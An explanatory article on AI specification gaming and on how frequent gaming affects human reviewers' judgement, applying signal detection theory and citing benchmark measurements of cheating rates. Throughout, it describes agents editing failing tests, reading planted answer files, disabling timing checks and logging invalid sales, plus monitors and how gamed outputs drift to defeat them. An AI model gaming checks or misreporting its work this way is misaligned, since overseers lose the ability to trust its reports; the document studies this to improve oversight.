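# Does frequent specification gaming make human overseers miss genuine AI findings?

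## Specification gaming and the work of reviewing AI output

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, occurs when an AI system scores well on a task by exploiting how someone specified or graded it, without doing what that person wanted. Some of the successes that AI systems report are therefore false, and human overseers have to separate them from the real ones. Overseers who see false successes often enough may begin to dismiss real findings too, including important warnings. Few researchers have tested this directly on AI output, but many have studied similar problems, such as how nurses respond to bedside monitors that give frequent false alarms.

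### A coding agent that edits its tests

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and change files by itself, to repair a payroll program that miscalculates overtime pay. The program fails three of its forty automated tests, and the company wants the agent to fix it so that all forty pass. The agent instead changes the expected answers in the three failing tests to the wrong figures that the program produces. All forty tests now pass and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug, but the program still miscalculates overtime pay.

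The case fits the definition in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which says that an action games the specification if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. A botched repair that fails the tests is therefore not gaming, and neither is an odd-looking repair that works. Gaming also happens outside code. In one of the paper's settings, a customer service agent can share its rating link with friendly customers more often than with angry ones. In another, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. Some models invent an answer, because the checking code checks only for an entry in the right format.

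Real agents behave much like the payroll agent. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a benchmark of coding tasks that no program can pass legitimately, and reports that leading models often pass them anyway by modifying the tests or redefining "equal" so that a wrong answer matches the right one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a similar case in its June 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code searched the running scoring system for the already computed answer and returned that. It also disabled a step that the timer depended on, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

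Two competent, careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same run counts as specification gaming, because the boundaries of the category are unclear. In one METR task, the agent often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored within reach and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but admitted that it is unclear whether trying to read answers that do not exist is cheating. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts altering or deleting a test as gaming whatever the result, but does not count merely reading the test files. An agent that alters a test and still scores poorly is therefore gaming under that rule, but not under a definition that requires a high score.

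### Judging claims and judging flags

An overseer, or reviewer, is whoever decides what to do with an AI output. This is usually a person but sometimes another model. Reviewing takes two forms that are easy to confuse.

Sometimes the reviewer has to judge a claimed finding, which is any output that a model presents as a success, a discovery or a warning before anyone has checked it. The reviewer can accept it, investigate it or dismiss it. A claimed finding is genuine if it is correct, and a genuine finding is critical if ignoring it would do serious harm. The payroll agent's "bug fixed" was a false claimed finding. A week later, the same agent might correctly report that the program erases the records of anyone who changes bank. The reviewer would remember the edited tests. Investigating would show whether the report is true, but it takes time, and the reviewer eventually has to accept or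 dismiss the report.

| The claimed finding is | Reviewer accepts it | Reviewer dismisses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | Correct acceptance | Miss |
| Gamed or wrong | False acceptance | Correct dismissal |

At other times the reviewer judges a gaming flag, a warning from a colleague or an automated monitor that a model probably gamed its task. The reviewer either upholds the flag and rejects the output, or clears the flag. Suppose one of the payroll tests had contained an arithmetic error, and the agent had corrected it and said so. A monitor that looks for edited test files would flag this too, and the reviewer should clear the flag.

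| The flagged output is | Reviewer upholds the flag | Reviewer clears the flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gamed | Correct: the gaming comes to light | False acceptance of the gamed output |
| Honest and correct | Miss: a genuine finding goes in the bin | Correct: the flag was a false alert |
| Honest but wrong | Wrong accusation, though the output deserved rejection | Correct about gaming, but the work still failed |

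The phrase "false alarm" can mislead across these two tables because it has two meanings. Psychologists use it for an observer's mistake, such as reporting a tone when there was none, while engineers use it for a device's mistake. "False alert" is a safer name for the system's error, meaning an alarm or a claimed finding with nothing real behind it. A reviewer who believes a false alert lets bad work through if the alert is a claim of success, and throws good work away if it is a flag on honest work.

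Distrust therefore leads to opposite errors in the two jobs. A reviewer who has stopped believing claims will miss genuine findings, while one who has stopped believing flags will clear too many of them and let gamed work pass. Frequent real gaming makes genuine findings harder to accept in both jobs, because it makes claims less believable and flags more believable.

For one set of tasks, METR's staff picked out suspiciously high scores and inspected those runs by hand. For another set, where scores could not stand out in that way, they had a second model read the transcripts and report suspected cheating. Both methods produced so many false positives that METR used them only to select runs for people to read. Some runs were easy to judge because the model had described its own trick. Others required knowledge of the task to tell whether a high score came from a clever optimisation or a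 hack.

Flags are especially hard to judge because an honest failure can look the same as cheating. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a bookkeeping task in which an agent reconciles orders and sees a score for the share it has marked complete. He scripted three runs that all had a perfect score but had correctly reconciled only half of the orders. In one, the agent worked through every order but made mistakes. In another, it did three of six and marked all six complete. In the third, it did three and removed the other three from the list. A reviewer who sees only score and progress cannot tell the honest failure from the two hacks. Failures are far more common than hacks, so a monitor that treats every gap between score and progress as manipulation will flood reviewers with false alarms, as Kezendirane notes.

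### Sensitivity, criterion and base rate

Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence, separates sensitivity from the criterion, which a plain accuracy score combines. Sensitivity, written d-prime, is how well a reviewer can tell genuine cases from false ones, regardless of any leaning toward accepting or rejecting claims. The criterion, also called the threshold or response bias, is how much evidence the reviewer demands before accepting a claim. A reviewer who dismisses everything will never accept a gamed output, but this requires no ability to tell genuine cases from false ones.

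Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a memory test in which a person looks at 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw that one" every time. The person may have an excellent memory, or may remember none of the faces and tend to say yes. A tester can distinguish these only by mixing in new faces. Likewise, in AI oversight, the number of gamed outputs a team catches is a poor measure of its judgement unless somebody also counts the genuine outputs it rejected.

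In *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2021) showed 422 Dutch adults images of banknotes for one second each. Before each block, they told participants that a third, a half or two thirds of the coming notes were counterfeit, though the true share was always half. When people expected more fakes, they caught more fakes but also rejected more genuine notes. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, did not reliably improve. The shift in their criterion, or how readily they called a note counterfeit, was statistically weak in this group (p = 0.088) and clearer when the researchers repeated the experiment with 66 students (p = 0.029). Reviewing someone's code for an afternoon is very different from glancing at a banknote, but it involves the same two kinds of error, and in this study suspicion alone reduced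 one while increasing the other.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same two measures for people who check AI outputs. They treat an error as the signal, so "yes" means reporting a mistake. A reviewer who readily says "yes" therefore sets a high criterion for accepting claims.

The base rate is the share of cases in a stream that are genuine. If ten of every hundred claimed findings are correct, the base rate is 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms or claims that turn out to be true. For gaming flags, it can be low even when the monitor is right about most outputs. If the large majority of outputs are honest, the monitor has many more chances to flag an honest output wrongly than to catch a gamed one.

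### Fatigue and distrust

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to true alarms caused by earlier false ones. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of volcano warnings, describes it as a loss of credibility and of willingness to act. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that designers often set alarm thresholds very low so that few dangerous events are missed, and that most alarms are then false.

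Alarm fatigue is a reduced response after long exposure to many alarms, whether false or merely unimportant. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no settled definition, but they note that too many true alarms can also cause it. This is the clearest reason to distinguish it from the cry-wolf effect, which is distrust of the alarms' accuracy. A person can come to distrust alarms after a few false ones, without the habituation to many alarms that causes fatigue.

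Medical writing often blends distrust with fatigue. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, for example, defines alarm fatigue as a desensitisation that conditions staff to distrust or ignore alarms. Hospital staff sometimes separate the two. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, who thought the hospital's electronic alerts were ineffective, expressed distrust without fatigue: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". An intensive-care nurse in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* compared long exposure to building up a tolerance, without implying that the alarms were wrong: "your threshold for alarms increases".

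Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two possible forms of fatigue: overload, in which people have too much to sort through, and desensitisation, in which they respond less to the same alert over time. In the records of 112 primary-care clinicians, those who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, a sign of overload. The researchers found no decline over time in responses to newly introduced reminders, though they could follow only six of those.

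Halving the number of claims that reach a reviewer, while keeping the same proportion spurious, should reduce fatigue but not distrust. Fatigue can also lead to different errors, since a tired nurse may silence a monitor while a tired supervisor of AI agents may approve everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a human with one that refers five hundred, and argues that each referral uses up attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve actions without scrutiny. Tired reviewers presumably do whatever takes least effort, so the design of the approval screen may determine whether they miss genuine findings or accept false ones.

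### The hypothesis and its rivals

The worry about missed findings is a chain of three claims:

1. Reviewers see specification gaming often.
2. Their criterion for accepting claimed findings rises.
3. They miss genuine findings that they would otherwise have accepted.

Any step between frequent specification gaming and missed genuine findings can fail. For example, reviewers may not notice the gaming, in which case it cannot make them sceptical and, if anything, gives them misplaced confidence.

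Seeing false information does not automatically make people stricter about what they accept. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports three online experiments in which 3,196 people looked at pages of search results about Covid-19. A false result near the top of the page did not reduce trust in the accurate results below it, but a banner warning that the sources might be unreliable did. Participants saw only one false result on one page, so the experiments do not show what happens after months of exposure. They do suggest that a warning about unreliability can reduce trust more than a single encounter with it, and reviewers of AI output often hear about specification gaming.

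A higher criterion makes a reviewer miss a genuine finding only when the evidence for it falls between the old standard and the new one. A report of a security hole that comes with a working demonstration would probably pass either. A suspicious reviewer may also investigate more, which takes time but need not lead to any misses. Some rise in the criterion is sensible. If most claims are unfounded, a reviewer should ask for more evidence, and a few misses may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false acceptances. The rise is harmful when the missed findings are critical, or when the criterion goes higher than the base rate justifies.

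Reviewers may instead stay too trusting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of automation bias, the habit of over-trusting automated outputs, and of approval requests so frequent that review becomes a reflex. If so, reviewers' typical mistake is accepting output they should reject, and some scepticism would help.

The other rival hypothesis is that experience of gaming makes reviewers better at telling gamed runs from honest ones. Someone who has caught an agent editing tests knows to look at the test file first, and so can clear an honest run faster. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes training reviewers in which errors to expect and how to tell correct output from output that merely sounds fluent, but it does not report results from such training. The banknote study gives the hypothesis faint support. The students could look for as long as they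 liked, and van der Horst and colleagues report that trust had an adverse effect on their sensitivity, so suspicion may have made them somewhat better at telling genuine notes from counterfeits.

These possibilities produce different patterns of error. If reviewers have raised their criterion for accepting a finding, they miss more genuine findings and accept fewer false ones. If they are too trusting, they keep accepting many false findings and rarely miss genuine ones. If they have learned to distinguish genuine findings from false ones, they make fewer errors of both kinds. An experiment that shows people only gamed outputs cannot distinguish learning from a higher criterion, because people would accept fewer of those outputs in either case.

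## What signal detection theory predicts when gaming is common

When most claims are false, even an ideal reviewer will dismiss some genuine findings. Signal detection theory lets us calculate how many. Only misses beyond that number suggest that frequent gaming has damaged the reviewer's judgement.

### Two overlapping curves

The simplest version of the theory, the equal-variance model, combines everything a reviewer notices about an output into a single score for apparent quality. A bug fix scores high if the tests pass, the code changes look sensible and the agent's explanation fits them. Genuine outputs score higher than gamed ones on average, but some gamed fixes look better than some genuine ones. The model has only two groups, so "gamed" here covers every false finding, including honest mistakes.

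*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the overlap with eye pressure, which tends to be high in glaucoma. In its invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so doctors who rely on pressure alone will make mistakes no matter where they draw the line between healthy and diseased.

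The equal-variance model assumes that the scores of gamed and genuine outputs form two bell curves of equal width. Scores are in standard deviations, a unit of spread, and about 68% of each group scores within one standard deviation of its average. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the two peaks, so if the average gamed output scores 0, the average genuine output scores d-prime. The reviewer accepts every output that scores above a cut-off, x, called the criterion, and dismisses the rest.

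Two people with the same d-prime can perform very differently. Wixted imagines one person in a memory test who recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. This corresponds to a d-prime of 2 with the cut-off midway between the peaks. A second person recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old. The second person gets fewer answers right overall (74% against 84%) but also has a d-prime of about 2, because they remember the faces just as well and only have a lower cut-off.

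Moving the cut-off always reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In another illustration by Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts whenever the chance of breast cancer reaches 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. If the radiologist acted at 2% instead, she would find 95 of the cancers but wrongly alarm 50 of the healthy women. The mammograms are equally clear in both cases, and the better cut-off depends on how common cancer is and how much harm each error does.

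### Finding the best cut-off

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses expected value to find the best cut-off. A cut-off's expected value is the sum of the values of the four possible outcomes, positive or negative, each multiplied by how often that outcome occurs. The best cut-off is the one with the highest expected value.

A shortcut is to imagine lowering the cut-off very slightly. The reviewer now accepts a few more outputs, all of which score almost exactly x. For each genuine one among them, the reviewer gains the value of a correct acceptance, which psychologists call a hit, and avoids the cost of a miss. For each gamed one, the reviewer gives up the value of a correct dismissal and pays the cost of a false acceptance. Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile until these gains and losses balance. At the balancing point,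 the height of the genuine curve divided by the height of the gamed curve equals a number called beta:

β = [P(gamed) / P(genuine)] × [(value of a correct dismissal + cost of a false acceptance) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Swets and colleagues present the formula in this form and credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 while working on electronic signals. The first bracket contains the base rate and the second contains the stakes. Beta rises as genuine findings become rarer or false acceptances become more harmful, and falls as misses become more harmful.

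For two equally wide bell curves, the ratio of the heights at any score x is e raised to the power (d′x − d′²/2), where d′ is d-prime. Setting this equal to beta and solving for x gives the best cut-off:

x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the peaks. The second term raises the cut-off if beta is greater than 1 and lowers it if beta is less than 1. Because d-prime is in this term's denominator, the same beta moves the cut-off further for a reviewer who has more trouble telling the two groups apart.

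In terms of probability, the rule is to accept a claim if the chance that it is genuine, given the base rate and how the claim looks, exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a false acceptance. It is one half if the two errors are equally bad, and one in eleven if a miss is ten times as bad.

### How many genuine findings an ideal reviewer misses

The table gives a reviewer's best cut-off in several situations, with the shares of genuine and gamed claims the reviewer would accept at that cut-off. The reviewer's d-prime is 2 in all but the last two rows. "Equal stakes" means the second bracket in the formula for beta equals 1, and "misses ten times worse" means it equals one tenth.

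| Claims that are genuine | d-prime | Stakes | Best cut-off | Genuine claims accepted | Gamed claims accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | Equal | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2 | Equal | 2.10 | 46% | 2% |
| 10% | 2 | Misses ten times worse | 0.95 | 85% | 17% |
| 10% | 3 | Equal | 2.23 | 78% | 1% |
| 10% | 1 | Equal | 2.70 | 4% | Under 1% |

When the genuine share of claims falls from 50% to 10%, the ideal reviewer goes from accepting 84% of genuine findings to accepting 46%. This stricter cut-off produces fewer errors than keeping the old one or dismissing every claim. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are genuine and 900 are gamed. The reviewer misses 54 of the genuine ones and accepts 16 of the gamed ones, making 70 errors. With the old cut-off, the reviewer would miss only 16 genuine findings but accept 143 gamed ones, making 159 errors. Dismissing every claim without reading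 it would produce 100 errors.

The stakes can cancel this effect almost completely. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false acceptance, beta is 9 × 1/10, or 0.9, and the best cut-off is slightly below the midpoint. The reviewer then accepts 85% of genuine findings and 17% of the gamed ones, about 155 out of 900, so nearly two thirds of the accepted claims are false. That might be reasonable if the claims concern critical security holes and accepting one means spending an hour on further investigation, but it would be unwise if accepting one meant installing untested code in a hospital.

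Raising d-prime reduces both kinds of error. When 10% of claims are genuine and both errors matter equally, a reviewer with a d-prime of 3 accepts 78% of genuine findings and only 1% of gamed ones. That reviewer makes about 34 errors per 1,000 claims, compared with 70 at a d-prime of 2. At a d-prime of 1, the best policy is to dismiss almost everything, which produces about 99 errors, one fewer than rejecting every claim unread.

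Strong distrust can therefore be a sensible response to poor evidence. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, compare this to walking barefoot through a cluttered room. People slow down in poor light because they see less well and so act on weaker signs of danger, even though the room has no more obstacles than before and stepping on one hurts no more. A reviewer who cannot tell good code from bad has a similar reason to rely heavily on the base rate.

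### When misses are the reviewer's fault

A reviewer who follows a rational policy will still miss some genuine findings, so a rise in misses alone does not show that gaming has eroded the reviewer's vigilance. A critic would also need to show that the reviewer has raised the cut-off beyond the optimum, ignored the stakes, or become worse at telling genuine outputs from gamed ones.

Raising the cut-off too far does more harm than good even when missing a genuine finding and accepting a false one are equally bad. Suppose that 10% of claims are genuine but the reviewer, after a month of frequent gaming, believes that only 2% are. The formula then gives a cut-off of 2.95, and a reviewer with a d-prime of 2 accepts 17% of genuine findings. Compared with the correct cut-off, the reviewer misses about 29 more genuine findings per 1,000 claims to avoid about 15 false acceptances.

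*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of an excessive shift, though its reviewers were language models. Five models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models rejected more of the correct recommendations when they saw a more detailed account of how an assistant had reached them. In the most susceptible model, the share rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The five models together already caught 99.3% of the errors when they saw no such account, so stricter review could catch almost no more. The detailed accounts caused this shift, rather than any experience of gaming, but the experiment shows that a reviewer can become much stricter with almost no benefit.

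Ignoring the stakes can do more harm than misjudging the base rate. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false acceptance, but the reviewer uses the cut-off for equal stakes. The resulting 54 misses and 16 false acceptances per 1,000 claims add up to a loss of about 555 units, counting a false acceptance as one unit. The right cut-off reduces the loss to about 301. People plausibly make this mistake. *Category discriminability, base-rate, and payoff effects in perceptual categorization* (Bohil and Maddox, 2001) found that subjects came closer to the optimum when the base rate varied than when the payoffs did. Lynn and Barrett add that when the base rate and the payoffs call for opposite biases, people who neglect payoffs may be biased in the wrong direction. Reviewers of AI output face this conflict when genuine findings are rare but important.

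An organisation can make the problem worse by judging reviewers on the percentage of decisions they get right. This may encourage them to dismiss rare warnings, because dismissing them is usually correct. Lynn and Barrett analysed an experiment in which 67 people judged facial expressions for points and misses were heavily penalised. People who were readier to report the target expression got fewer answers right but earned more points.

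A fall in d-prime is harder to recognise because it can look like prejudice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that lapses of attention, weak motivation and poor training can all keep overseers from noticing relevant cues. A reviewer who stops opening the test files loses some of the information that separated genuine fixes from gamed ones. If this reviewer then dismisses nearly everything, an observer might diagnose both poor judgement and excessive suspicion. Lynn and Barrett argue that such a person may have only one impairment, low sensitivity, and that the strong leaning towards dismissal may be a healthy adjustment to it. On their account, a reviewer with low sensitivity and an ordinary leaning could be worse off because they have not adjusted.

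The right amount of scepticism also depends on the system under review. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who receive advice from an AI system, and finds that a neutral leaning is best when the person and the system are equally accurate. Leaning toward the system's advice helps if the system is more accurate, but can hurt if the person is. A reviewer who learned to be strict with an unreliable model may therefore be too strict with its successor. For example, if the share of genuine claims rises from 10% to 50% but the reviewer keeps the cut-off at 2.10, they will still miss 54% of genuine findings, while the best cut-off would miss only 16%.

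### Why frequent gaming makes flags more credible

Frequent gaming makes claims less credible but gaming flags more credible. Consider a monitor that catches 95% of gamed outputs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Its positive predictive value depends on how common gaming is:

Predictive value = (share gamed × 0.95) / (share gamed × 0.95 + share honest × 0.05)

| Per 1,000 outputs | 2% gamed | 30% gamed |
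| --- | --- | --- |
| Gamed outputs that the monitor flags | 19 | 285 |
| Honest outputs that the monitor flags | 49 | 35 |
| All flags | 68 | 320 |
| Predictive value | 28% | 89% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but nearly nine in ten of its flags are correct when gaming is common, while most are wrong when gaming is rare.

Computer security is a more extreme example. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a small network that generates a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from real intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson believed that a security officer faced with such a high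 share of false alarms would quickly learn to ignore every alarm, even when there were few enough to investigate them all, but he did not test this on people.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists, citing measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal in these conditions is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A team whose models rarely game would face the same difficulty with gaming flags. As gaming becomes more common, a larger share of the flags is correct, and reviewers have less reason to stop believing them.

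Accurate flags for minor gaming can hide more important ones. Suppose that three outputs in every 1,000 involve something dangerous, such as an agent disabling a safety check, and that the monitor flags all three. When 2% of outputs are gamed, these are three of 68 flags, about one in 23. If minor gaming rises until 30% of outputs are gamed, they are three of 320, about one in 107. The predictive value has more than tripled, but a reviewer has to read far more flags to find a dangerous case. Alarm fatigue could set in here even if every flag were accurate. Axelsson acknowledges a related gap in his analysis, which separates intrusions from non-intrusions but ignores differences between kinds of intrusion.

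Credible flags also make reviewers more likely to reject correct work. Suppose that all honest work is correct, that rejecting honest work is as bad as clearing gamed work, and that a reviewer with a d-prime of 2 examines each flagged output using evidence independent of the monitor's. At 2% gaming, the best policy clears 93% of the honest outputs that the monitor flagged and rejects about 3 of the 49. At 30% gaming, it clears only 48% and rejects about 18 of the 35. The monitor raises fewer false flags when gaming is common, but the reviewer upholds about five times as many.

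A reviewer who upheld every flag would discard all 35 correct outputs. If discarding correct work were ten times as bad as passing gamed work, the best policy would discard only about 5 of the 35, but it would also let through about 53 of the 285 gamed outputs. So even as flags become more credible, it is not safe to accept them automatically. A flagged output might contain the one finding that matters, and a reviewer cannot tell from the monitor's good record whether that particular output is gamed.

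### Where the model is too simple

The bell curves describe evidence that does not adapt to the reviewer, such as eye pressure. Gaming is different because training and repeated attempts favour outputs that score well on the checks in use. If reviewers look mainly at test results, gamed outputs will tend to have excellent test results. The gamed curve then moves toward the genuine one, and d-prime falls even if reviewers are just as careful. The effect could be severe. If d-prime falls from 2 to 1 when 10% of claims are genuine, the best policy accepts only 4% of genuine findings instead of 46% (bottom row of the table of cut-offs).

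Gaming can also make a single cut-off a poor rule. An output that looks impossibly good, like the o3 program whose timer showed it to be almost infinitely fast, may be more suspect than one that looks merely good. If gamed outputs vary more in apparent quality than genuine ones, the curves are no longer equally wide, and the best rule may be to accept a middle band and distrust both extremes. A reviewer following that rule would sometimes reject a genuine breakthrough because it looked too good, whereas a reviewer who raised a single cut-off would mainly reject genuine findings whose evidence looks weak.

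The equal-variance model also gives every claim in a stream the same stakes, whereas real findings range from spelling mistakes to dangerous security holes. Averaging the stakes can give the wrong cut-off. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues imagine a commuter who looks at the sky and decides whether to cycle or drive. A commuter caught on the bicycle loses 10 points in light rain and 90 in heavy rain. The best cut-off for the average loss of 50 is not halfway between the best cut-offs for 10 and 90. A reviewer would do better to use a lower cut-off for findings that would be critical if true. This works only if the reviewer can judge seriousness independently, since an AI model could otherwise get a weak claim accepted by exaggerating its importance.

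Besides accepting or dismissing a claim, reviewers in practice can rerun a test, ask a colleague or leave the claim unread. Swets and colleagues suggest using several cut-offs at once for graded responses, so that moderate evidence leads to another examination and strong evidence leads to treatment. But every further check takes time, so Ndichu and colleagues count alerts left undecided separately from wrong decisions and track how far accuracy falls during a shift. They report that overloaded analysts skim by severity or suppress whole categories of alert, which creates blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit.

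Limited time can cause more misses than distrust. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 200 of 1,000 claims, chosen at random, and 100 of the 1,000 are genuine. The reviewer will read about 20 of the genuine claims. With a d-prime of 2 and equal stakes for misses and false alarms, the reviewer will accept about 9 of those 20 and miss the other 11 by demanding strong evidence. The remaining 80 genuine claims go unread, and would be missed even if the reviewer trusted every claim. Models of reviewer fatigue start from this kind of limit and bear on how many claims a team should send for review.

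The formula for beta also assumes that the reviewer knows the base rate. Reviewers have to estimate it from experience, and Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, note that signal detection theory doesn't specify how experience moves the criterion. That experience may also be misleading. Swets and colleagues warn against judging a diagnostic method only on cases that went as far as surgery or autopsy, which tend to be more obvious. A reviewer who investigates only flagged outputs and estimates the base rate from them makes a similar mistake. With the monitor described above and 2% gaming, 28% of flagged outputs are gamed, fourteen times the overall rate. Applying that figure to unflagged outputs would be a serious error, since only about one in 900 of them is gamed.

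Reviewers are also more likely to find out about false acceptances than about misses. If they accept a gamed bug fix, the bug is likely to reappear and someone will complain, but they may never learn that a warning they dismissed was correct, especially when the harm comes much later or falls on someone else. Reviewers can therefore remember mostly false acceptances and keep raising the cut-off past the optimum, believing that experience justifies it.

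## How often current models game their tasks, and how reliably it is detected

Measured rates of specification gaming run from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four recent models on two existing sets of programming problems. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by gaming them. All four gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks. In EvilGenie, nearly all the problems have an honest solution, and no model gamed more than 2% of them. A reviewer can therefore learn little from a gaming rate without knowing which tasks it comes from.

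### Recent measurements

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cybersecurity skills by having them find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The models are expected to hack the system, but rules limit what they may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules, for example by searching the internet for solutions, without being prompted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates for five models, each run 475 times, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI considers its figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. But the figures also include failed attempts, which would not give a reviewer false successes to assess.

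In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer tasks, such as searching a large log file or training a small predictive model. Thaman laid out the files much as public benchmarks do, which left some shortcuts open. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them instead of searching the log.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in the data. In one of their three tasks, seven agents had to predict a number for each row of a table. The rows came in groups that shared a hidden offset, as repeated readings from one faulty sensor might, and the same groups appeared in the training data and the public test. An agent could score well by looking up a group's earlier values, but this was useless on a hidden test with new groups. Whether this always counts as gaming is debatable, because half of the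 runs asked only for the best score, and looking up past values is sensible if the same groups will keep appearing. However, agents gamed 54% of the runs in which the instructions explicitly ruled out such shortcuts.

Roth and colleagues' own benchmark puts the reference solution and the tests in a folder the agent can reach, and records whether the agent opens them. Not every run in which the agent opens them would deceive a reviewer. In one, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it.

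| Measurement | Tasks | What counts as gaming | Rate by model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thaman | Multi-step data and programming jobs | Using leaked answers, tampering with checks, skipping required steps and similar | 0% to 13.9% |
| AISI | Cybersecurity tests | Any forbidden or out-of-scope action aimed at the goal, even if it fails | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Roth and colleagues | 89 terminal tasks with planted answers and no warning | Opening the planted solution or tests | Up to 47.7% |
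| Prasad and colleagues | Prediction tasks with planted shortcuts | Submitting a solution that depends on a shortcut | 20.8% to 76.1% |

Models also game non-technical tasks. In one of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but there are too few valid sales to meet its quota. Some models log invalid sales to make up the difference. Every model in the study gamed at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed least often.

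### Why the rates differ so much

How often the same agents game a task depends heavily on the type of shortcut. Prasad and colleagues found gaming in 82.5% of runs on the task with shared groups, but in 16.3% of runs on a task where the labels were coin flips, so the honest answer was that there was nothing to learn.

Visible scoring may also encourage gaming. In its June 2025 post, METR reported that o3 gamed 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually gamed every run. METR suggested this was because o3 could read RE-Bench's entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the agent ran in different software, so the comparison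 does not isolate the effect of visible scoring.

Difficulty has a clearer effect. Thaman made harder versions of the same jobs, with more data and tighter limits, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The average gaming rate across the 13 models doubled, from 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never gamed the standard versions, gamed 1.8% of the harder ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) found a larger contrast where honest work could not reliably succeed. Nine of its 154 problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some correct answers. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote the expected answers into its code on four of those nine problems, but on only one of the other 145. Gaming seems to be most common on the hardest tasks, where a genuine success would often be most valuable.

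Selection makes gaming even more common among the outputs that people notice. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of software repairs. In 63% of the successful repairs, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

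That figure covers only successful runs, and gaming makes a run more likely to succeed. Suppose agents game 100 of 1,000 runs, and 90 of those pass. If honest runs pass 30% of the time, 270 of them pass, and gaming accounts for a quarter of all successes. On a harder task, where honest runs pass only 5% of the time, 45 of them pass, and gaming accounts for two thirds of all successes. A reviewer who reads only the successes on very hard tasks could find that most are gamed, even though agents game only one run in ten.

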